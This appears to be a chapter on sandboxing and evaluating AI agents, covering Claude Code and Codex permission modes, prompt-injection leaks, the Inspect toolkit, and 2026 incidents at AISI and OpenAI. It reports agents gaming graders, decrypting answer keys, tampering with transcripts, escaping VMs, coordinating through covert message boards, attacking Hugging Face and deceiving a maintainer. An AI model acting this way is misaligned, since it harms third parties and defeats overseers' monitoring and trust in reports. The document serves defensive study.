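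Claude Code has two kinds of exception. When a sandboxed command tries to reach a new host, the connection waits while somebody decides. If Ana says yes, the host stays open for the rest of the session, and she can also save the choice for later sessions. The other exception is wider. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can run it again with a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, which removes the file and network limits for that run. The permission mode determines who approves:

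| Claude Code's mode | Who decides on a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user |
| Auto | A classifier, meaning a model that judges whether the action is acceptable |
| Don't ask | Nobody; Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody; the command runs |

A standing rule can also approve the retry. Ana might tell Claude Code always to allow commands that begin with `python`, because she is tired of confirming test runs. If a Python command later fails in the sandbox, the same rule lets Claude run it again outside, without a prompt. Since a Python program can do nearly anything, the rule removes most of the sandbox's protection. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, and an organization can disable the retry.

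In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. It works with or without a sandbox, so it also reviews shell commands that no boundary confines, whereas Codex's reviewer examines only requests to cross the boundary. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about what the reviewer should read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a file can't reach it through the file's contents.

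Without the earlier output, Anthropic's classifier can't tell whether an agent that wants to cancel job 123 looked up that number or invented it, unless the user mentioned it. OpenAI's reviewer can check the earlier output, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic tried giving its classifier the extra text and found that it did worse on overeager actions, where an agent goes beyond what the user authorized while trying to help.

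### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic has published three figures that people could easily read as measures of safety:

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 93% approved | Permission prompts that Claude Code users accepted | Whether they should have accepted them |
| 84% fewer prompts | The fall in prompts in Anthropic's own use of the sandbox | What the commands did without a prompt |
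| About 83% caught | Overeager actions that auto mode blocked, out of 52 real cases | Overeager actions that nobody noticed |

Anthropic reads the first figure as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share had reached 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate on its own is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

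Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While each tester worked on a coding task, the experiment changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so Ana would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, and it is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

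The 84% reduction in prompts comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox. The figure doesn't measure safety, since switching off every prompt would achieve a 100% reduction. Suppose a month's work used to produce 1,000 prompts and now produces 160, and that ten of the original commands were dangerous. If all ten tried to upload private files to unknown servers, the sandbox would block them or hold them for a decision. If all ten deleted work in the project directory, most would now run without a prompt. The reduction is 84% in both cases.

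Fewer prompts may still help indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully. The experiment makes that plausible, but to show it, Anthropic would have to compare how many harmful actions got through with and without the sandbox.

The 83% does concern harmful actions, but the sample is small. Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

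Anthropic also tested the classifier on two larger sets, where it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. A more cautious first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

OpenAI reports a similar trade-off in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within the company, the sandbox handled 9,280. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask in three. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. Like the 84%, this figure measures how often people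 are interrupted.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer's safety on artificial cases, and it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. They warn that testers still found ways to mislead it, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

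### When the approver has been deceived

In the exercise where Claude Code leaked an employee's cloud credentials, the employee had pasted in a prompt from an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The product relied on that employee's judgment, and Anthropic's model-level defenses didn't help either, because they compare what an agent does with what its user wants, and the user had supplied the prompt. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing, and concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak.

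Turning on Claude Code's sandbox with its October 2026 defaults would provide only part of that protection. The defaults would still let commands read the credentials. Because the upload would go to an unfamiliar host, Claude Code would hold the connection and, in manual mode, ask the employee whether to allow it. An employee who believed the task was routine might well say yes. The boundary holds only if the deceived employee can't open it. An administrator can arrange this by blocking access to the credentials and locking the list of allowed domains, so that Claude Code refuses other hosts without asking.

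By August 2026, Anthropic had instructed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request. This reduces the dependence on the user's intentions that the exercise exposed, but the classifier still has to recognize a leak to block it.

After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read the chat. The researchers then added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

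### A leak through an approved address

Cowork needs to call Anthropic's own service, so `api.anthropic.com` was on its egress allowlist. The leak that an outside researcher reported went through this address. Besides its hidden instructions, the planted file contained the attacker's *API key*, a secret string that identifies an account to a service. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to Anthropic's file-storage service, and the proxy let the request through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic had kept the user's credentials out of the virtual machine, but this didn't prevent the leak because the attacker had supplied their own.

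After the leak, Anthropic came to see each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations, because an entry gives the sandbox every function available at that address. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could answer questions also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Similarly, an entry for GitHub, which programmers need for downloading code, also lets a program publish code if it has an account to publish with.

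The repair added a condition to the proxy's rule:

- Before: pass the request if its destination is on the list.
- After: pass the request if its destination is on the list and, for Anthropic's service, it carries the session token issued to this virtual machine.

A request with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that an attacker could use to make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. It has to decrypt the traffic to make these checks. Anthropic placed it inside the virtual machine because a request's origin is clear only there. Anthropic's server couldn't distinguish a Cowork request with the attacker's key from any other customer's request.

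This kind of check works when every legitimate request should carry one known credential. For Git, the proxy in Claude Code's web version checks the credential and also what the request would do, for instance that it pushes code only to the branch configured for the task. It attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass. A policy for each function of each service would be much safer than a list of domains, but somebody has to write it and keep it current.

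OpenAI (2026) describes a domain list for its own staff's Codex sessions that permits any address under `openai.com`, blocks a popular text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Anthropic's lesson applies here too, because whether it is safe to permit every `openai.com` address depends on what a request with somebody else's key can do at any of them.

### The case for containment first

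Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the chance that something goes wrong and the damage that could follow, which it calls the *blast radius*. Better training and classifiers reduce the chance. The possible damage grows as agents get more access, and only limits on the environment cap it. Anthropic therefore recommends designing the containment before steering the model's behavior.

Training, prompts and classifiers change how likely an agent is to do something, so they will sometimes fail. In one test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A sandbox boundary, by contrast, doesn't depend on judging anyone's intent. An agent can't send out credentials that never enter its sandbox, whoever gave the instruction.

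This argument is strong, but only for things the boundary really excludes, and the Cowork leak shows how easily a designer can be wrong about what those are. Anthropic also learned from its incidents that hypervisors and system-call filters held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed. Old, widely used components have survived many more attacks than anything a company builds for a new product.

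Users also have to tolerate the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues report that people frustrated by Codex's restrictions switch to full access or write rules that allow every command beginning with `python`. Anthropic similarly notes that a sandbox takes effort to maintain, since each new tool may need its own configuration. A classifier that rarely interrupts people may protect those who would otherwise have turned off all protections.

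Anthropic's defaults reflect that compromise more than the company's stated principle. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions, but the sandbox stays off until the user enables it. Anthropic's documentation describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Anthropic also warns that the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work, and recommends putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

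A classifier can make distinctions that a boundary can't. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A network policy that allows the site for ordinary work would have let the report through, but auto mode stopped it. The classifier now also checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there.

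Neither company's automated reviewer normally examines the edits central to Ana's task. Codex's reviewer receives only requests to cross the boundary. Claude Code's auto mode allows file edits inside the project without running the classifier, on the grounds that the programmer can review them later through version control. An agent can therefore loosen the date test without triggering a request in either product, and Ana will find out only if she reads the changes.

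## The Inspect toolkit: isolation in agent evaluations, and whether a score can be trusted

Unlike Ana, the designer of an evaluation writes down the correct answer in advance, or a program that recognizes one, so a computer can score the result as soon as the agent stops. A company may use the score to decide whether a model is ready for release, and a government may use it to decide whether the model would make cyberattacks much easier. Accepting a score for such a purpose is promotion, just as merging a patch is.

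The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It released its evaluation framework, *Inspect*, as open source in April 2024, and followed it with a set of plugins for isolating agents in August 2025. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute has helped three other testers adopt the plugins: METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

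### One test item from start to finish

The framework's documentation, AISI's *Sandboxing*, contains a very small example. The question is whether the current directory contains a file named `bar.txt`, and the correct answer, called the *target*, is "Yes". The model has one tool, `list_files`. Inspect handles the item roughly like this:

1. It starts a new Docker container and copies `bar.txt` into it. Every item gets its own container, so that one can't disturb another.
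2. It sends the question and a description of the tool to the model, which runs somewhere else, often on its developer's servers.
3. The model replies with a request to call `list_files` on the current directory.
4. Inspect runs the tool's Python code in its own process, outside the container. That code sends a single command, `ls`, into the container.
5. The container runs `ls`, and Inspect puts the output into the model's next prompt. If `ls` fails, the model gets the error message and can try something else.
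6. The model answers "Yes" and requests no more tools.
7. A scorer, which also runs outside the container, looks for the target in the answer. Inspect records the item as correct and removes the container.

The target never enters the container, so an agent with complete control of the container still wouldn't find it there. AISI also values this arrangement because every command comes from outside, so Inspect initiates everything that happens inside. But the commands' output has to return to Inspect, and AISI is considering the risk that a future agent could use that output to attack Inspect's own code.

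Inspect's tools run outside the sandbox container, except for any work they explicitly send to it. A tool that deletes a file with an ordinary Python call therefore deletes it from the evaluator's machine. Turning off the container's network also has no effect on Inspect's web-search tool. Similarly, Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover its file tools.

The score can also overstate what the model did. A model that guesses "Yes" without listing any files gets full marks. A model that replies "I can't say yes or no" probably does too, since the scorer only looks for the word. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but in serious evaluations, too, the scorer often checks the final answer and people infer from a correct answer that the model did the work.

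Truncated output can make a score wrong even if the model behaves perfectly. When a command prints more than 10 MB, Inspect's built-in sandboxes drop the beginning of the output and still report success. A scorer that counts failed tests in that output could miss failures reported in the missing part. AISI recommends writing long output to a file, because reading a file that is too large produces a visible error.

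### Tooling, host and network

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. *Tooling* isolation controls which tools a model can use and whether it can execute code. *Host* isolation keeps the model from escaping to or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls which other systems the model can contact, including the internet.

An evaluation can be strict on one axis and lax on another. One that asks a model chemistry questions and gives it no tools needs little protection for the host. A coding test might let the agent run any program in a container with no network access. A cybersecurity test might isolate the agent strongly from the host by running it in a virtual machine, but give it unrestricted internet access.

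The August 2025 toolkit offered three ways to build the environment:

| Option | What it provides | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | One or more containers on one machine | Getting started, and tasks that need a few connected computers, such as an attacker and a target |
| Kubernetes | Containers that start and stop automatically as demand changes | More complex environments and large numbers of runs |
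| Proxmox | Virtual machines | High-risk evaluations that need strong host isolation |

At the time, AISI was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but it was also running more tests of whether an agent could escape. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, leading models in March 2026 could often break out of containers with common configuration mistakes, although none solved the hardest test scenarios. After a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.6 repeatedly escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a tester quoted in Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) concluded that such a machine can't contain an agent of this kind.

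By November 2026, Inspect's documentation listed seven kinds of sandbox. The additions are two cloud services (Daytona and Modal), another virtual-machine system (Vagrant) and OpenShell, the Nvidia runtime that uses Landlock. An eighth setting, `local`, runs commands directly on the evaluator's machine with no isolation.

The current documentation also covers configuration details that could affect security and scores. If the evaluator supplies no container settings, Inspect generates some that turn the network off. A custom settings file replaces the generated one completely, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default, so someone who writes a file just to raise the memory limit can accidentally put the agent online. The default container image can also change when its publisher updates it, so two models tested months apart may have had different software available. Evaluators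 can prevent this by specifying an exact version of the image.

Inspect now blocks a Docker sandbox from writing to a folder on the host unless the evaluator turns on a setting whose name starts with `unsafe`. With write access, an agent could edit the settings file and give the next item's container more privileges. AISI also advises against relying on a restricted user account inside a container, because a capable model may gain administrator rights there.

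### How a contained agent earns a false score

Suppose an evaluator turns Ana's broken date function into a test item. Coding benchmarks often take a real bug that programmers have since fixed and give the agent the project as it stood before the fix. But Git stores a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project. If the evaluator copies that folder without removing the later versions, the agent can look up the fix in its own workspace.

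The Claude models that Anthropic caught searching version history took this route, which can satisfy all of Su and Wen's conditions for containment. The score is still wrong, because it is meant to measure whether the model can repair a function, and the model has only shown that it can use Git.

Claude has also identified the benchmark it was taking and then decrypted the answer key. Benchmark designers encrypt answers mainly to keep them out of search results and training data, and they often publish the means of decrypting them because other people need the answers to run the test. This encryption protects the answers from a program that collects web pages indiscriminately, but not from an agent that recognizes the test and looks for the decryption key.

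An agent can learn more from its sandbox than the designers expect. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and took some precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently, and its score would then measure only its behavior under test.

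Anthropic gives no rates for its two cases. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman give rates for CAISI's past evaluations, whose transcripts CAISI searched with an AI tool. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where an agent gets information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Type | Runs solved by cheating |
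|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

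These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. The first three are too small to change most conclusions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, so 0.3% is one or two items. The last is large enough to change a ranking. A model that legitimately solves 20% of CVE-Bench and cheats on another 4.8% would rank above one that legitimately solves 23%. The figures also pool all the runs CAISI searched, so the rate for a particular model could be much higher or lower.

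A stricter sandbox policy helps much more with contamination than with grader gaming. An agent without internet access can't look up a walkthrough. But grader gaming requires a change to the scorer, because an agent that crashes the target server may be using the same access it needs for the intended attack, and a policy that blocked the crash could make the test impossible.

AISI's own audit produced higher figures, partly because it counted attempts as well as successes. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, a language model read the full record of each cybersecurity run and flagged actions that were outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model in the analysis had tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the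 rates from the institute's chart:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than the others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as capability. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing results, and as far as they know, no published score includes successful cheating. But cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

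In one case in the audit, the evaluators had misconfigured an item so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed and set off an alarm. An impossible item can't produce a meaningful score, and an agent that won't give up has little left to try except interfering with the test itself.

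Scores can also be too low. Evaluators usually cap how much compute an agent may use on a task, and AISI has found that raising the cap changes the measured capability. An agent may therefore score low only because it reached the cap.

### Repairing the test

The most direct way to prevent contamination is to take the answers out of the environment. For the date function, the evaluator would delete every version of the project after the bug and turn off the network. If the agent has to install packages, the evaluator can provide a copy of the package library from before the fix. Inspect keeps the target outside the sandbox, but it copies in whatever files the evaluator lists, so somebody has to check those files for answers. None of these steps removes an answer the model memorized in training.

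Next, the agent shouldn't be able to change the grader. If the test file is in the workspace from the start, the agent can loosen the test, as Ana's did. The evaluator can instead copy the file in after the agent has finished. But the test runs the agent's code, so it still has to run in a sandbox. If the scorer uses the agent's own container, the agent may have altered the program that runs the tests or left something running in the background.

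Grading in a fresh environment avoids that. The scorer starts a second container from the original image, copies in only the repaired date function from the agent's workspace, adds the original tests and runs them there. Inspect supports several named containers for one item, so an evaluator could build this by keeping the agent's tools from addressing the second one. The scorer should read the function from the agent's container with the agent's own file permissions. Otherwise it may read as the administrator, and a link left by the agent could lead it to a file the agent couldn't open.

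With this arrangement, Ana's agent would gain nothing by loosening the test, because the original test would still run against its function and fail. But the function would pass if it contained the right results for the dates in the test. Hamin and Edelman found agents adding such test-specific logic, and a clean container doesn't prevent it. Any finite set of tests has the same weakness, whether it grades a benchmark or decides which code a team accepts.

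Hamin and Edelman also recommend putting clear rules in the task prompt and agreeing on what an agent may use in each benchmark. Some of what looks like cheating happens because the rules are ambiguous. If one laboratory lets agents search the web for documentation and another doesn't, their scores aren't comparable, even if every agent follows its instructions. Written rules also make violations easier to identify.

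Somebody then has to read the transcripts to look for violations, because they show whether an agent fixed a bug itself or copied the fix. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, these two histories can look the same to a scorer that observes only the final answer.

AISI tried two shortcuts for detecting cheating, asking the models and reading their written reasoning, and found neither reliable. When asked whether they had done anything prohibited, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have sincerely thought it was allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the actions in question. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. So a reviewer has to examine what the agent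 did and can't rely on its account of why.

### The July 2026 test with an open network

A week after publishing that audit, AISI discovered a more serious problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to find protected data on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. The institute ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a real attacker. For the same reason, it had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

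In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their coding assistants to run harmful code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because someone was careful.

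One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material. Besides being dangerous, this makes the evaluation less reliable as a measurement. Evaluators repeat a task to get independent results and give each run its own sandbox so that the runs can't affect one another, but here some runs could still affect others through GitHub.

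On July 28, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI terminated every run within an hour of the alert.

None of AISI's agents broke out of their sandboxes, whereas in OpenAI's incident the same month, agents used a permitted channel to get out of environments that were supposed to be isolated. AISI's policy let its agents contact anyone, so they had no network boundary to get past. In effect, the institute had approved every message, upload and code submission in advance.

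Downloading a tool from a known site was easy to justify because it changes nothing for anyone else, unlike submitting code to a stranger's project. A read-only proxy rule like Sandlock's would have allowed the downloads and probably stopped both the submission and the messages. It would also have made the test less realistic, because real attackers can post things. AISI had judged the open network an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

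Evaluators can keep some of the realism without releasing anything by simulating the outside world too. In September, AISI reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The projects were simulated, so no real maintainer had to catch the code.

AISI attributes the July behavior to several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed the instruction. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. They were trying to get the data they had been told to find, and a scorer that checked only for that data would have recorded a success if an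 agent had obtained it by attacking a stranger.

Later experiments make it doubtful that the missing instruction is the easiest thing to fix. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to the attack and let it continue. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the institute edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, it agreed that attacking would be harmful. Explicitly forbidding the attack might have worked better, but the result suggests that a model's knowledge of the harm is a poor substitute for a control on what leaves the sandbox.

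Anthropic ran similar replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this from a fresh start, because the replays began in a situation that had already led to an attack once. In the original evaluation, 21% of Mythos 5's runs included at least one action of this kind.

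AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by October 1 it had tightened its internet controls, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, and was resuming most of its work. Internet access now requires a specific justification. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from older evaluations, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behavior that nobody had noticed at the time.

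## OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation incident: a permitted channel out of isolated environments

AISI had given its agents an open network, whereas OpenAI, in the same month, intended its agents to have no internet access. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service for installing software, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry.

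On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the whole incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, examined why the agents acted as they did. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the detailed account of those comes from OpenAI itself.

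### The evaluation and its package store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a piece of software and has to turn it into a working attack. As proof, it has to retrieve a *flag*, a string of characters that it should be able to get only by breaking in. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it had turned off its usual filters against cyber misuse so that they wouldn't hide what the models could do. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of it.

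Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet access. It still needed software packages, just as Ana's agent needed one for time zones, so OpenAI ran an internal package store called Artifactory. A store of this kind works like this:

1. The agent asks the store for a package.
2. The store looks for a saved copy.
3. If it has none, it downloads the package from a public library on the internet and saves it.
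4. It passes the package to the agent.

This arrangement is common and sensible, because only the store needs an internet connection. But all these agents shared one store, and OpenAI had given many of them the same login.

### Two months of warnings

The incident began during training on May 8, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get to the internet through the store, failed, and left a stray file behind. Four days later, an agent missing a different file reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes in the store and added their own. Their shared login let them do this, so they didn't have to break into anything to create the first message board.

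| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, a team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Rebuilt the store with tighter rules and resumed the evaluations |
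| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not detect it |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| July 19–20 | Took over part of OpenAI's research cluster | Responded to an alert, stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

When OpenAI rebuilt the store, it removed the shared login and blocked the routes the agents had used. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the messages. The new round of ExploitGym used tens of thousands of agents, and many of them had impossible tasks because the named flaw didn't allow an attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

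On July 8 one of these agents asked for help. Because the old kind of note no longer worked, the agents put their messages in the names of folders, which they could create with only the permission needed to install a package. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents had joined.

The next day, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container, and a second agent independently did the same. The second agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it, and it got out through the package store instead.

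On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. By the end of July 13, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, gained administrator access to some of its computing clusters, and copied four private code repositories. They went from the first server process to that level of access in less than 13 hours.

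Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company until July 20, when it was investigating the takeover of its own cluster. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, and by July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model.

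### How many agents joined, and why

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those 700 were a small share of the agents OpenAI launched, but they included more than 90% of the agents that had already spent several hours on the board when the attack began. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group and because they tended to help other agents.

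OpenAI's report says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that, in the attack itself, they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and this explanation fits the evidence better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so a stolen answer key would have added little. They were concerned that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, which they had inferred from a passage in the paper that introduced ExploitGym.

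As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. A large part of the attack was therefore research into a check that wasn't on. If the agents had been less cautious, they might have left Hugging Face alone and given OpenAI false scores.

The same worry led agents to tamper with the record of their own work. At least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, show at least one command that differs from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Either way, a transcript is good evidence only if the agent can't access the part of the system that records it, and some of these agents had gained access to the part that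 runs their commands.

### A sandbox reaches whatever its services can reach

In the notation that Su and Wen use for containment, the agents' network rule was roughly net(*P*) = {package store}. The agents reached Hugging Face without breaking this rule. They sent requests to the store and made it contact other hosts for them.

Let *N* be the services that a policy permits and *C* the ones among them that the agent can take over. Then

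reach(*P*) ⊇ *N* ∪ ⋃ reach(*s*), for every *s* in *C*

An agent that can take over a service can therefore reach at least everything that service can reach, and the same rule applies again to whatever the service connects to. An administrator writes down *N*, but nobody writes down *C*, because it depends on undiscovered flaws in the services and on how good the agent is at finding them. *C* can grow when a company trains a better model, even if nobody changes a setting.

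The Claude Cowork leak used a function that Anthropic offered to all its customers. OpenAI's agents went further and got the store to do things its operator had never offered to anyone, so nominally limiting the store to its intended functions would not have been enough.

When the agents took over their virtual machines, host isolation (one of AISI's three axes) had failed, but the network controls still blocked a direct connection. A stronger virtual machine would have been worth having, but it would not have removed the store.

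A safer store would hold a fixed collection of packages and have no internet connection. An agent that took it over would gain little beyond packages it could already install. But some tasks will need a package the store doesn't have, and the agents that started probing the store in May were the ones blocked in this way. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from its research containers.

### A store that every sandbox reads and writes

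Cutting the store off from the internet would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have exchanged messages. If one sandbox can change something that another can read, there is a channel between them:

writes(*P*₁) ∩ reads(*P*₂) ≠ ∅

Each policy may look harmless alone, and somebody has to compare the two to see the channel. With tens of thousands of agents using one store, the store connects every pair of them. Lampson described a program that leaves data in a file for its owner to collect. Here, another agent collects the data and reads it as part of its next prompt.

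Such a store is hard to make read-only because when an agent requests a package it lacks, the store fetches and saves it. Even a plain request can therefore change what other agents see. METR found that agents first noticed one another through traces of these downloads, and only later started writing messages on purpose.

Each message left one sandbox and entered another without any person or program deciding to allow either step. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (METR had to redact the last part), sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of thirty agents that METR picked at random had received work traceable to it. Some agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budget and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. Text from unfamiliar agents in a package store persuaded them to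 give up the goal OpenAI had set them.

Stored messages also outlast the agents that write them. On July 19, agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator control. Stopping the earlier runs would not have prevented this.

The store can also belong to someone outside the company. Moody (2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki in the spring and used it to collaborate on tasks, at one point under a name made to look like an administrator's. AISI's agents left each other notes on GitHub.

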